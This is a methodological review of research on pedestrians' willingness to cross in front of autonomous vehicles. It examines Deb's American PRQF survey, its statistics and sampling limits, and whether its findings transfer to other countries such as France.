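# Pedestrian receptivity to autonomous vehicles across countries: do American survey findings transfer?

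## What pedestrian receptivity is and what it means for a finding to transfer

Pedestrian receptivity is a person's willingness to cross the road in front of a self-driving vehicle and to accept such vehicles on local streets. Deb, Strawderman and colleagues built the standard questionnaire for measuring it, the PRQF, from the answers of 482 people in the United States (*Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess Pedestrian Receptivity*, 2017). Researchers in other countries have since used the questionnaire, but whether the American results hold there depends largely on the kind of result.

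### The vehicle and the person on foot

An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, and any passengers only choose the destination. Many studies call it a "fully autonomous vehicle" (FAV) to distinguish it from cars that automate only part of the driving.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task while it is running. A Level 3 car still needs a human who can take over on request. A Level 4 car doesn't, but it can drive itself only within certain limits, while a Level 5 car would drive anywhere in any conditions. The level numbers in older American work can mislead readers who know only this scale. Deb (2017), in *Pedestrians' Receptivity Toward Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, the dissertation behind the questionnaire,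 follows an earlier government scale on which Level 4 was the top. International surveys can mislead readers into assuming more automation than the survey covered. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed answers from 17 countries, but they were about Level 3 cars, which have someone in the driver's seat.

Passengers choose to use an AV and get a ride from it, while pedestrians encounter AVs without choosing to, because the cars are on their streets. Pedestrians also take the impact of a crash directly, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China*. The first known case of an AV killing a pedestrian was in March 2018, when a test car hit someone in Tempe, Arizona (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026, *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous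 Vehicles*).

Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*, distinguish explicit communication, such as eye contact and gestures, from implicit communication, which is the movement of the vehicle itself. An AV still communicates through its movement, but it has no driver to make eye contact or gesture. Schwartz and Gronier (2025), in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, cite evidence that pedestrians tend to stop relying on eye contact even when someone is sitting in the AV but not driving it.

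The loss of communication with a driver may be smaller than it sounds. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, observed 701 encounters in Leeds, Munich and Athens, and rarely saw drivers honk, flash their headlights or gesture. Pedestrians who answered a questionnaire after crossing reported relying more on what the vehicle did than on cues from the driver. Studies disagree about how much eye contact matters.

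Manufacturers and researchers have proposed to fill the gap with external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, symbols, text or sounds on the outside of an AV that tell other road users what it will do. Google filed the first known patent for one in 2013, according to Tran and colleagues. Since then designers have tried light bars, robotic eyes and crosswalks that the car projects onto the road. Nobody has settled whether AVs need eHMIs. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, note that international standards documents from 2018 and 2025 give guidance on using them but take no position on whether they are necessary.

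### Willing to ride, unwilling to step out

A woman might ride home in a driverless taxi most evenings and like it, but when she is on foot, she might wait on the kerb until the same model of car has gone past.

Her acceptance, meaning her willingness to use, ride in or buy an AV, is high, but her receptivity is low. The two are consistent because a mistake by the car would probably only jolt her in the back seat, whereas on the crossing she could lose a leg. Her trust, meaning her belief that the AV will do what it should, such as detecting a pedestrian and stopping, might be the same in both places. If she thinks the car would stop 99 times in 100, that is reliable enough for her to ride in it but not nearly reliable enough for her to step out in front of it.

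Suppose a researcher describes a crossing with an AV approaching and asks a pedestrian what she would do. She says she would wait. This is her stated intention, which a questionnaire can collect. A week later she is at a similar crossing, late and in the rain. The car is slowing and three other people have started across, so she goes. This is her actual crossing behaviour, and anyone judging from camera footage would count her as fully receptive. Deb concedes, about a companion questionnaire on general pedestrian behaviour, that people's answers could differ from what they do on the road. The same must be true of receptivity.

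The same person can count as a supporter, a sceptic or a confident crosser depending on what the researcher measured. Researchers often do not distinguish receptivity from related terms. Wang and colleagues treat it as similar to trust and acceptance. Nordhoff and colleagues define acceptance as willingness to use a system, but they measure pedestrians' intention to share the road with AVs, because pedestrians do not use the cars they encounter. They also object that willingness to cross is too narrow a measure, since many people will encounter AVs without ever walking in front of one. This is a fair objection and a reason to count acceptance of AVs on local streets as part of receptivity. Deb's own survey included a question about driverless vehicles in the respondent's area.

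Even researchers who separate the terms disagree on how they relate. Nutt (2019), in *Investigating the effects of open versus closed systems on trust*, holds that receptivity comes first, because a person must be willing to interact with an AV before she can trust it. In Deb's model, trust comes first, as one of the things that make a person willing to cross. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure*, complained of missing definitions and confused measures, and used separate scales for acceptance, trust, perceived safety and intention to use. The question respondents answered is a better guide to what a study measured than the word in its title. Anyone who compares an American receptivity figure with a foreign acceptance figure is comparing different attitudes as well as different countries.

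### Why the baseline is American, and who needs to know

Much of this is because Deb's study happened to come first. When Deb reviewed the field, studies had mostly asked drivers for their opinions, and there was no questionnaire on pedestrian receptivity to AVs. Deb recruited only US residents, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which is a quick way to get several hundred answers. The first numbers were therefore American, and later studies elsewhere have had to start from them.

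Research on external interfaces comes from a different mix of countries. In the review by Tran and colleagues, 173 publications had a first author in Germany and 82 had one in the United States. A finding about vehicle signals that is assumed to be American may therefore come from another country, so its origin is worth checking.

Whether findings transfer matters to companies that launch AVs abroad because they have to decide how the car behaves at a crossing. If local pedestrians are warier than the company assumed, they and the car wait for each other. If they are bolder, they learn that the car always yields and walk out whenever they like, which Wang and colleagues expect to happen in Chinese cities. Companies must also decide what lights or displays, if any, to put on the outside of the car, and they have chosen differently. Waymo has tried a roof display in the United States, Mercedes-Benz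 has approval for turquoise marker lights, and most publicly documented AVs in China appear to run without any dedicated interface.

### Four things that can transfer

A finding transfers if it also holds in another country. The test for whether it holds depends on whether the finding is a level, a factor structure, an association or a design effect, and a country can match the United States on one of these but not another.

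In an often-quoted finding from Deb's survey, 39.00% of respondents agreed and another 8.92% strongly agreed with the statement "I would feel safe to cross roads in front of FAVs", for a total of about 48%. This figure is a level, meaning how common an attitude is in a population or how high the average score is. To show that it holds in Japan, for example, researchers would have to put the same statement, in good Japanese, to a representative sample of Japanese pedestrians and get a result close to 48%. With 482 people drawn at random in each country, the two figures could easily differ by six percentage points through chance alone. Deb's respondents were a convenience sample, people who were easy to reach, so the real uncertainty is larger. It is best to decide before the survey how big a gap would change the decision at hand. Otherwise, people may take a small, noisy survey's failure to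 detect a difference as proof that there is none.

A factor structure describes which questionnaire items go together. Deb wrote the items around five ideas: attitude, social norms, trust, compatibility and effectiveness. The Americans' answers instead formed three groups, which became the safety, interaction and compatibility subscales. Two of the attitude items ended up in different groups. "FAVs will make the roads safer" was in the safety group, with a statement that AVs can correctly detect pedestrians. The statement about feeling safe to cross was in the interaction group, with statements about letting one's family cross. The Americans seem to have separated their opinion of AVs in general from their feelings about an AV approaching them.

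People elsewhere may not make that separation, or may make a different one. Researchers could settle this by translating the questionnaire, giving it to a new local sample and testing whether the American grouping fits the answers. Using software to find the best-fitting grouping is a different analysis. Whether scores are high or low doesn't matter for this test. The *French Adaptation and Validation of the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire* (2022) attempts this sort of check, using a questionnaire translated by a committee.

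An association is a link between two things within a population. In Deb's survey, for example, men scored higher than women on all three subscales. On the interaction subscale, which covers confidence about crossing, men averaged 3.81 and women 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The average man was reluctant to cross in front of an AV, but less so than the average woman.

If men in a second country averaged 2.81 and women 2.25, the overall level would be a full point lower than in America, but the association between gender and receptivity would be intact. If men and women both averaged 3.6, the association would be gone even though the overall level was about the same as in America. Showing that the association transfers requires a gap between men and women within the second country, in the same direction and of roughly the same size, from a sample with enough of each. Research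 outside America has the same problem. Saravanos examined whether the same factors shape acceptance across world regions because earlier work with the same model had sampled mainly Europeans.

Finally, a design effect is the difference that a feature of the vehicle makes, such as a light signal improving pedestrians' understanding of what the car will do. Deb put people in a simulated street with AVs that carried various signals or none. Their favourite signal was the walking silhouette, and the AV with no signal was among their least preferred. Experimenters can control which signal an AV shows but not whether a respondent is male, so this kind of experiment gives better grounds for saying what caused a difference than a comparison between men and women does.

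To show that the effect holds abroad, researchers would repeat the experiment with local pedestrians, with and without the signal, and compare the results. Asking people whether they like the idea of a silhouette gives much weaker evidence. The new experiment must also measure the same outcome as the original, because a pedestrian can prefer a signal but misread it, or understand it but still not cross. The American participants may have understood the silhouette because their pedestrian lights also show a walking figure, so it might have less effect in a city where people pay little attention to the lights.

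One problem with treating these separately is that comparing subscale scores relies on the factor structure. If the interaction items do not group together in Korean answers, a difference between Korean men and women on "interaction" is hard to interpret. A single statement, like the one behind the 48%, avoids this problem but is still difficult to translate.

Wang and colleagues argue that receptivity grows out of real experience with AVs, and conclude that research based on Americans would not suit other countries. If they are right about experience, that is a good reason to expect levels of receptivity to differ between countries. It is a much weaker reason to expect the gap between men and women to disappear, or a walking silhouette to stop helping. They also conclude that receptivity in China "must be very low", without surveying pedestrians there, because they had seen few Chinese studies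 and no tests by Waymo or Cruise in China. That was a guess about the level of receptivity. AVs have since arrived on Chinese streets, so researchers can now study the effect of experience there.

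## The American findings and how they were obtained

In 2017, few AVs were on American streets, so Americans had hardly any experience of them. Deb therefore based survey statements on theories of how people form intentions, and asked people to imagine crossing the street in front of an AV.

### Where the statements came from

The theory of reasoned action, from 1975, considers a person's attitude to doing something and their sense of what the people who matter to them would think of it. In 1985 Fred Davis adapted the theory to technology, replacing attitude with two beliefs, that the technology is useful and that it is easy to use. He left out other people's opinions, which he and a colleague restored in 2000. These models suit an office worker choosing a new program better than they suit a pedestrian facing an AV. Deb therefore kept attitude and social norms, took trust and compatibility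 (whether AVs fit the existing roads and rules) from a 2012 model of automation, and added effectiveness, because people lose trust in automation that fails.

The PRQF has no group of statements about perceived behavioural control, meaning a person's sense that an action is easy and up to her, although Deb noted that control had been the most important predictor in earlier crossing studies. Perceived behavioural control is part of Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, probably the most common theory in research on pedestrian crossing.

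Respondents rated sixteen statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also answered four questions about their interest in new technology, which Deb calls personal innovativeness, and twenty about their habits as pedestrians. In two further questions, they were given a description of an encounter with an AV and said how they would react.

### Who answered, and what they had just read

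Deb recruited 500 Mechanical Turk workers living in the United States and dropped 18 who failed an attention check. The remaining 482 came from 43 states. Participants had to have attempted at least 1,000 tasks on the site with an approval rate of at least 95%, so they were practised online workers. Their average age was just under 36. About 57% were men, two-thirds lived in urban areas and half had a college degree. Ages ranged from 19 to 70 according to the dissertation, and from 18 to 71 according to the journal abstract by Deb and colleagues.

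The introduction to the questionnaire is more worrying. Before rating anything, respondents read that an AV has radars, cameras and sensors that can detect other road users, and that driverless vehicles could reduce crashes with pedestrians and severe injuries. A few lines later, they rated their agreement that AVs detect pedestrians correctly and will make the roads safer. Some of the agreement must come from people repeating what they had just read, but nobody can tell how much without a second group who read a neutral introduction. If a foreign team translates the statements but rewrites the introduction, its results won't be directly comparable with the American ones.

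### What the Americans answered

These are the responses, with each side's degrees of agreement or disagreement combined. Rounding means that some rows do not add up to 100.

| Subscale | Statement, in brief | Disagree (%) | Neutral (%) | Agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | AVs will improve the transport system | 14 | 18 | 68 |
| Safety | AVs will make roads safer | 19 | 21 | 61 |
| Safety | AVs detect pedestrians correctly | 13 | 20 | 66 |
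| Safety | People important to me trust AVs | 26 | 35 | 38 |
| Interaction | I would feel safe crossing in front of AVs | 39 | 13 | 48 |
| Interaction | I would be comfortable with loved ones crossing | 40 | 17 | 42 |
| Interaction | I would tell family and friends to be comfortable crossing | 37 | 22 | 41 |
| Interaction | I would be more at ease doing other things while crossing than with ordinary cars | 65 | 11 | 24 |
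| Interaction | Crossing would take less effort | 55 | 16 | 28 |
| Interaction | Crossing would be pleasant | 42 | 30 | 28 |
| Interaction | People who influence me would think I should cross | 49 | 30 | 21 |
| Interaction | People important to me would not think I should cross (reverse-scored) | 47 | 28 | 25 |
| Compatibility | Traffic infrastructure supports AVs | 35 | 27 | 38 |
| Compatibility | AVs suit the transport system in my area | 36 | 27 | 37 |
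| Compatibility | AVs will interact well with vehicles and pedestrians | 16 | 27 | 57 |
| None | Interacting would not take much mental effort | 29 | 16 | 56 |

About two-thirds of respondents thought that AVs detect pedestrians correctly, but fewer than half would feel safe crossing in front of one. Evidently, some people believed that the car would detect them but still would not feel safe crossing.

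The 48% who said they would feel safe includes people who only "somewhat" agreed, and 39% disagreed, so opinion was split. Feeling safe also did not mean relaxing. When Deb asked whether respondents would be more at ease checking email or chatting while crossing in front of an AV than in front of an ordinary car, 65% rejected the idea. Someone designing for distracted pedestrians would get a very different impression from that answer than from the 48%.

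Two details could mislead anyone comparing these figures with a local survey. Deb writes that more than 65% agreed with both of the first two attitude statements, but for "FAVs will make the roads safer" the agreeing responses add up to just under 61%. The percentages for the reverse-scored statement are consistent with those for the neighbouring statements only if Deb flipped the answers before tabulating them, in which case 47% expected people close to them to be against their crossing.

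### From sixteen statements to three scores

Principal component analysis summarizes many answers in a few scores that preserve as much of the variation as possible. If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with three others, a single score can summarize all four. Each of the sixteen statements counts as one unit of variation. Deb kept only components that accounted for more than one unit, reasoning that a component should carry more information than a single statement. Three components met this threshold and together accounted for 60.46% of the variation: safety (24.33%), interaction (22.03%) and compatibility (14.1%).

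A statement counted toward a component if its loading, which works like a correlation between the two, was at least 0.40. The infrastructure statement had a loading of 0.864 on compatibility, well above the cutoff. The statement about crossing with less effort had a loading of 0.409 on interaction, so a slightly different sample could have excluded it. The statement about mental effort did not reach 0.40 on any component, so respondents rated sixteen statements but the scores use fifteen. Each subscale score is the simple average of the ratings for its statements, with four for safety, eight for interaction and three for compatibility.

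Deb then checked reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when the statements in a subscale correlate more strongly and also when there are more of them. The three alphas ran from 0.865 to 0.890, well above the usual minimum of 0.70. To reach an alpha of 0.87, three statements need an average correlation of about 0.69, while eight need only about 0.46. The Interaction score can therefore be reliable even if its statements are only loosely related.

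Deb tested the grouping with a confirmatory factor analysis, which starts from a fixed grouping and measures how well it reproduces the actual correlations. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.973, where 0.95 or more is good. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) was 0.061, near the lower, better end of the 0.06 to 0.08 range that Deb cites as acceptable.

That looks convincing until one asks who supplied the answers. RMSEA depends on the mismatch statistic (227.78), the degrees of freedom (81) and the number of people:

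RMSEA = √[(227.78 − 81) / (81 × (482 − 1))] = 0.061

The formula gives Deb's figure with all 482 respondents, but 0.087 with half of them. So Deb tested the grouping on the same people who had produced it, and a good fit was to be expected. Deb also followed the software's suggestions and let six pairs of similar statements correlate beyond what the subscales could explain, which improves the fit to this sample in particular. The three subscales describe these 482 people reasonably well, but confirming them for Americans in general would take a new American sample.

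### How the scores relate to crossing

Respondents imagined walking home from the shops and reaching a crosswalk without signals as a driverless vehicle approached. They chose one of five answers, from refusing to cross there to crossing in full confidence that the vehicle would stop. The three answers in between were to run across even though it had stopped, to cross only after making sure it had stopped, and to cross after seeing it slow down.

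Deb related these answers to the three scores with an ordinal logistic regression. The method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For any dividing line between the five answers, the model is:

log odds of a more willing answer = constant + 0.4383 × safety + 0.5815 × interaction + 0.0250 × compatibility

A one-point increase in the interaction score, with the other scores unchanged, adds 0.5815 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(0.5815), or about 1.8. For example, a woman with a 30% chance of choosing something bolder than "make sure it stops" has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. One more point on interaction raises her odds to 0.77, which is a chance of about 43%. A one-point increase in safety multiplies the odds by about 1.55, and the same increase in compatibility multiplies them by 1.03, which is too small to distinguish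 from no effect.

Deb concludes that interaction has the largest impact on crossing, but this ranking is uncertain. The test statistics imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.5 to 2.2 for interaction and 1.2 to 2.0 for safety, which overlap considerably. The range for compatibility is about 0.85 to 1.24, so it could have a modest effect in either direction.

The regression is also somewhat circular, because the interaction score used to predict whether a person says she would cross in front of an AV already includes whether she would feel safe doing so. The result is a useful check that people answered consistently, but much weaker evidence about what makes them cross. There was also no matching scenario with a human driver, so someone who waits for the car to stop could be wary of AVs or just careful around cars.

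On the other scenario question, about accepting driverless vehicles in the respondent's area, safety had by far the largest effect. Each additional point on safety multiplied the odds of a more accepting answer by about 3.6, compared with 1.5 for interaction and 1.3 for compatibility. All three effects were statistically significant.

### Who was more receptive

| Group | Safety | Interaction | Compatibility |
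|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4.93 | 3.81 | 4.35 |
| Women | 4.47 | 3.25 | 3.99 |
| Aged 18–30 | 4.87 | 3.80 | 4.46 |
| Aged 31–45 | 4.60 | 3.35 | 3.97 |
| Over 45 | 4.58 | 3.37 | 4.05 |
| Urban | 4.85 | 3.65 | 4.35 |
| Rural | 4.50 | 3.42 | 3.88 |

On average, every group approved of AVs (scoring above the neutral 4 on safety) but was reluctant to walk in front of them (scoring below 4 on interaction).

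The differences between men and women were statistically significant on all three subscales, but not huge. If the scores follow a bell curve, a man picked at random would outscore a woman picked at random on interaction about 62% of the time. Based on the average gaps and the crossing regression, the average man has about 1.7 times the average woman's odds of giving a more willing answer. Deb suggests that women miss the human contact with a driver while men put more faith in technology, but the survey did not test either idea.

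People aged 30 or under scored higher than both older groups on interaction and compatibility. For the effect of age on safety scores, Deb reports an F statistic of 3.68 and a p-value of 0.0699, which cannot both be right. With three age groups and 482 people, an F of 3.68 would give a p-value of about 0.026, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A p-value of 0.0699 corresponds to an F of about 2.68. The group averages and their spread imply an F of about 2.6, so the reported F is probably the misprint, and Deb is right to treat the effect as not significant. That F is worth checking against the journal version before it is quoted.

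Urban respondents scored higher than rural ones on safety and compatibility. They also scored higher on interaction, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076), so the survey does not show that urban residents are more willing to cross in front of AVs.

Personal innovativeness mattered more than any of these. Each extra point of innovativeness was associated with a score 0.34 points higher on safety, 0.27 higher on interaction and 0.28 higher on compatibility. Two people three points apart on innovativeness would differ by about a point on safety, more than twice the gap between men and women.

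People who reported more errors, lapses of attention or aggression as pedestrians scored higher on interaction, meaning they were more confident about crossing in front of an AV. The link was steepest for errors, with each additional point on the six-point error scale associated with a 0.25-point higher interaction score. Deb worries that such people will exploit a car that always brakes. They may, but one of the four error statements is about crossing in front of oncoming vehicles because they will stop, and people who expect human drivers to stop for them would naturally expect the same of AVs.

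The published accounts differ in detail. The journal abstract lists violations, lapses and aggression as the habits that go with confidence, but in the dissertation errors are significant and violations, such as crossing on red, are not (p = 0.084). Only the general pattern is safe to cite. Deb also reports that considerate pedestrians thought AVs were safer. However, Deb had found the scale for considerate behaviour neither reliable nor valid earlier in the same dissertation, and with a p-value of 0.044 among fifteen tests, the result could easily be due to chance.

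### What the sample supports, even for Americans

Deb acknowledges that Mechanical Turk workers may differ from the general population, and they probably do. Fewer than one in five respondents were over 45, compared with roughly half of American adults. People who have done a thousand small online tasks for money are also likely to be comfortable with new technology, and more innovative respondents scored higher on every measure. If the average American were one point less innovative than the average respondent, Deb's slopes would put the national safety score about a third of a point lower. The 48% is best read as a figure for fairly young, online Americans in 2017.

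The associations are more reliable than the averages. A sample with too many men and too few pensioners can still give a fair idea of the gap between men and women, provided the men and women who do online tasks differ from each other in roughly the way that other men and women do. Assuming this is much safer than assuming that the workers' average matches the nation's.

All the answers about crossing are stated intentions towards a vehicle that most respondents knew only from the news and the short introduction. Deb describes AVs as still in research and development, and says that most pedestrians had never encountered one. The survey did not ask about exposure, so readers cannot separate the answers of the few who had.

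### Later American surveys

Nutt gave the PRQF to 399 more Mechanical Turk workers in a 2019 thesis and added the three subscale averages into a total between 3 and 21. The average total was 13.69, compared with about 12.5 in Deb's survey, so Nutt's respondents were more receptive. They were also more often male (68%) and urban (79%), but judging by the differences between groups in Deb's survey, that accounts for only about 0.3 of the 1.2-point difference. The two surveys came from the same university and used the same website and statements, two years apart, so a gap of this size between America and another country may not be due to culture.

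Despite high totals, few people were bold about crossing. On the imagined crossing, 44% of Nutt's respondents would make sure the vehicle stopped first, 24% would not cross there at all, and only 5% would cross with full confidence. Fewer than 1% chose a still bolder answer that Nutt had added, which was to stand in front of the vehicle because it would do no harm.

Nutt partly agrees with Deb about who is receptive. Innovative people and pedestrians who take more risks trusted the AV more, and older people trusted it less, though all three correlations were weak. Gender and place of residence made no significant difference. These results don't clearly contradict Deb's, because Nutt correlated the traits with a single question about trust rather than with Deb's subscales. Nutt also reported significantly higher trust and receptivity for AVs on a restricted site, such as a company campus,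 than for AVs on public streets. However, the p-values were 0.09 and 0.06, which miss the usual 0.05 threshold, and a direct comparison of the trust answers found no significant difference (p = 0.819), so the result is a poor basis for planning a campus launch.

The better evidence on gender comes from Winter, Rice and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Pedestrians' Perceptions and Willingness to Interact with Autonomous Vehicles*. They did not use the PRQF, but they included a human-driven car for comparison, which Deb's scenario lacked. Americans, especially women, tended to be less willing to cross in front of the driverless vehicle. The team also tested whether emotions explained this, and found that fear helped explain the drop in willingness among both sexes, as did happiness among women. This explanation was at least based on measurements, unlike Deb's speculation about human contact.

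*How the older population perceives self-driving vehicles* (Rahman, Deb and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 173 Americans aged 60 and over, a group mostly missing from Deb's original sample. As potential passengers, respondents were positive about trust, social norms and using the cars, but as pedestrians they were neutral or negative about everything except usefulness. This fits the lower interaction scores among Deb's over-45s, but the survey had no younger respondents, so it cannot show how much age affected these views. Respondents who knew more about self-driving vehicles tended to view them more favourably.

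In *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025) found that perceived control, the missing factor, predicted the intention to cross in front of an AV, as did attitude and what other pedestrians were doing. They recruited 212 people, not necessarily all American, through research contacts, social media and professional forums. Earlier work had found no significant relationships for the opinions of people close to the respondent, so the team replaced these with the behaviour of others at the crossing. Two of the eight statements in Deb's interaction subscale are about the opinions of people close to the respondent. Even for Americans, the PRQF might therefore be improved by replacing its statements about family approval with ones about whether crossing feels easy and under the pedestrian's control.

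These respondents still had little experience of AVs, averaging 1.67 on a five-point scale. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, companies had been testing AVs. *Sharing the road with autonomous vehicles* analysed a 2019 Bike Pittsburgh survey of pedestrians and cyclists, including their experiences of sharing roads with the vehicles. Positive perceptions outnumbered negative ones, and people most often praised the cars for obeying traffic rules and driving more safely than humans. Most complaints were about not feeling safe or comfortable around them. The survey did not use the PRQF, so we cannot tell from it how much Deb's averages would differ among people who meet AVs on their own streets.

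## Checking that the questionnaire measures the same thing in another country

On Deb's safety subscale, urban Americans averaged 4.85 and rural Americans 4.50. If a team translated the questionnaire and got an average of 4.60 in Lyon, people there might be a little less impressed with AVs than urban Americans are, or the questionnaire might work differently there. The translator may have picked a weaker word for "safer", the four statements may not measure a single attitude in French, or people in Lyon may avoid the ends of a rating scale. Any of these could give two people with identical attitudes different scores.

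Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers, on average, whatever their country or language. Until researchers have checked for it, a difference in scores between two countries could come from the questionnaire rather than from people's attitudes.

### From an attitude to an answer

The check starts from a simple model of how someone rates a statement:

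answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

Researchers can't observe the attitude directly, so they pick a zero point for it, such as the American average. The intercept is the average answer of people at that zero point, and it depends on how easy the statement is to agree with. The loading is how many points the average answer rises when the attitude rises by one point. Error is everything else that affects an answer, such as a misread word. If a statement has an intercept of 4.6 and a loading of 0.9, people whose attitude is one point above zero will give an average answer of 5.5.

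Researchers fit this model to several countries at once and make it stricter in three steps. Öztürk, Lehtonen and colleagues define these steps as configural, metric and scalar invariance in *Decoding acceptance of driver monitoring systems*.

| Step | What must match | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements group together | Whether the same subscales exist |
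| Metric | Loadings as well | The size of associations, such as the gap between men and women |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average scores |

If the groupings differ, the comparison ends there. If they match, the loadings come next. Within one country, men and women answer the same translation, so the intercept cancels out:

men's average − women's average = loading × (men's attitude − women's attitude)

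If the loading is 0.9 in America and 0.45 in Korea, the same difference in attitude produces a gap half as large in Korea. With equal loadings, the two gaps are comparable even if the Korean statements are easier to agree with. (This assumes that Korean men and women read the statements alike, which researchers can test in the same way.)

Comparing the countries' averages is harder, because the intercepts no longer cancel:

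difference in averages = difference in intercepts + loading × difference in attitude

The left side equals the difference in attitude only if the intercepts are the same in both countries. Comparing levels between countries therefore requires all three steps, while comparing associations requires only two. An experiment on vehicle signals also avoids the intercept problem, because people in the same country answer the same questions with and without the signal. If the experimenters record whether people cross, they hardly need the questionnaire.

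*Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars* (Tolbert and Nojoumian, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb that a step fails if forcing the loadings or intercepts to be equal across countries lowers the comparative fit index by 0.01 or more. If one statement causes the failure, researchers can let its loading or intercept differ between countries and base the comparison on the other statements.

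### What one translated statement can do

Suppose that French and American pedestrians have identical attitudes and that three of the four safety statements are perfectly translated. The French version of the fourth, "FAVs will make the roads safer", means something closer to "AVs could make the roads safer". That is easier to agree with, so the average French rating for this statement is 0.8 higher than the American one. The subscale score is the average of the four ratings, so the French score is 0.8 / 4, or 0.2, higher.

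The gap between urban and rural Americans is 0.35, so one loosely translated verb can shift the score by more than half that amount. The same error would add 0.27 to the score for the three compatibility statements and 0.1 to the score for the eight interaction statements.

A larger sample makes this false difference more likely to be statistically significant. With 482 people in each country and a standard deviation of 1.3, a difference of 0.2 has a p-value of about 0.02, so the team would report a significant difference between countries. With 2,000 people in each, the p-value would be even lower, and the team would be more confident in the false result.

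A test of the intercepts can catch the translation slip, because French answers would be 0.8 too high on one statement and normal on the other three. It would miss a translation that raised answers to all four statements by 0.2, because a real difference in attitude would look much the same. The test compares statements with each other, so researchers can't use it on a single statement, such as the one behind the 48% who would feel safe crossing.

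### How the statements get into another language

The cheapest method is for the researchers to translate the questionnaire themselves. In back-translation, someone who has not seen the original translates the new version back into the original language, and the team compares the result with the original. In a committee translation, several bilingual people translate the questionnaire separately and then agree on one version.

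For their *French Adaptation and Validation of the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire*, Gronier, Schwartz and Latour used a committee of two native French speakers with expertise in human factors. Each translated all sixteen statements, and the two then met online to agree on the wording. Many of the agreed versions were new sentences rather than either person's draft.

Some wording choices in the French translation changed the meaning. The American statement "FAV is compatible with all aspects of transportation system in my area" describes the present, as did both translators' drafts. In the version they agreed on, AVs "vont pouvoir fonctionner" (will be able to operate) with local transport and its infrastructure. Someone who thinks the streets are not ready yet but soon will be could reject the American statement and accept the French one.

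The reverse-scored statement has a similar problem. In English, people important to the respondent *would not think that she should* cross in front of AVs. In French, they would tend to think that one *should not* cross. A woman whose family has no opinion could agree with the English version and disagree with the French. Only a comparison of intercepts would show whether either change affected the answers, but a back-translation would probably have exposed both. However, a stiff, literal translation can easily pass a back-translation check.

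Other teams translated their questionnaires differently. Nordhoff and colleagues used Google Translate, corrected the German themselves and asked roughly 20 experts whether the questions were clear. A market research firm translated the questionnaire for Öztürk and colleagues, and a researcher who was fluent in both languages and new to the survey then checked each version. The international survey that Saravanos analysed was professionally translated, pre-tested in several rounds and given a small trial launch. An outside checker helps because people who wrote the questions know what they meant and can read that meaning into a poor translation.

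### French speakers grouped the statements differently

Gronier and colleagues recruited through their social networks, online advertisements and email, and got 584 usable questionnaires out of 627. Cronbach's alpha for the whole questionnaire was 0.932, but this doesn't prove that the translation works. With sixteen statements, an average correlation of only about 0.46 between them is enough to reach that figure. A high alpha shows that the answers are correlated overall, but doesn't show whether they form the same groups as in America.

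They did not. A principal component analysis, the method that Deb had used, again produced three components, but with different contents.

| Statements | American group | French group |
|---|---|---|
| AVs improve transport, make roads safer, detect pedestrians (3) | Safety | General |
| Feeling safe, comfortable and at ease about crossing (6) | Interaction | General |
| Little mental effort (1) | None | General |
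| People important to me trust AVs (1) | Safety | Social norms |
| Whether others would think I should cross (2) | Interaction | Social norms |
| Fit with infrastructure, local transport and other road users (3) | Compatibility | Compatibility |

Only the compatibility grouping stayed the same. The Americans' opinions of AVs in general grouped separately from their feelings about crossing in front of one, but the French speakers' did not. These groupings depend on whether the same people give relatively high answers to both kinds of statement, so every French speaker could still rate crossing a point lower than AVs in general.

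Gronier and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis to compare three ways of grouping the questions: the American grouping, their own three components, and the five ideas Deb started from. They judged the five-factor version best, although Deb's own data had not supported it, and recommend scoring the French questionnaire that way.

This is weaker support than it sounds. A model with five factors has more freedom to match the data than one that merges three of them, so some improvement in fit was guaranteed. The mismatch statistic divided by its degrees of freedom was 4.867, above the team's target of less than 3. With 584 people, that ratio gives an RMSEA of about 0.081 by the usual formula, just above the 0.08 limit. The exploratory and confirmatory analyses also used the same respondents, as in America.

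A second French validation weakens the case for the five factors. According to Nordhoff and colleagues, Dommes and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce either the American three factors or the French five. Instead, they found positive attitude, social norms and compatibility. Those labels are close to the three components in the table, so the two French samples seem to have produced much the same pattern, which differs from the five-factor theory.

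The questionnaire may mostly measure a general liking for AVs. Before rotation, the step that spreads variation more evenly across components, a single component accounted for 50.5% of the variation in the French answers. Öztürk and colleagues cite a study of partly self-driving cars in which one acceptance factor accounted for 55%. If the questionnaire does mostly measure general liking, the boundaries between subscales depend on the remaining variation and could easily shift from one sample to the next. Total scores might then be more comparable across countries than subscale scores, but this would need to be tested.

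American findings are hard to compare with French results because the recommended French scoring has no safety or interaction score. Researchers can easily average the French answers into Deb's subscales, but doing so imposes a grouping that the French exploratory analysis did not find.

### Who was receptive in the French sample

Receptivity differed by gender among the French speakers (p < 0.001), as it had among the Americans. But the test compared three groups, including one of ten people who preferred not to give their gender, so it does not show on its own that men scored higher by a similar amount.

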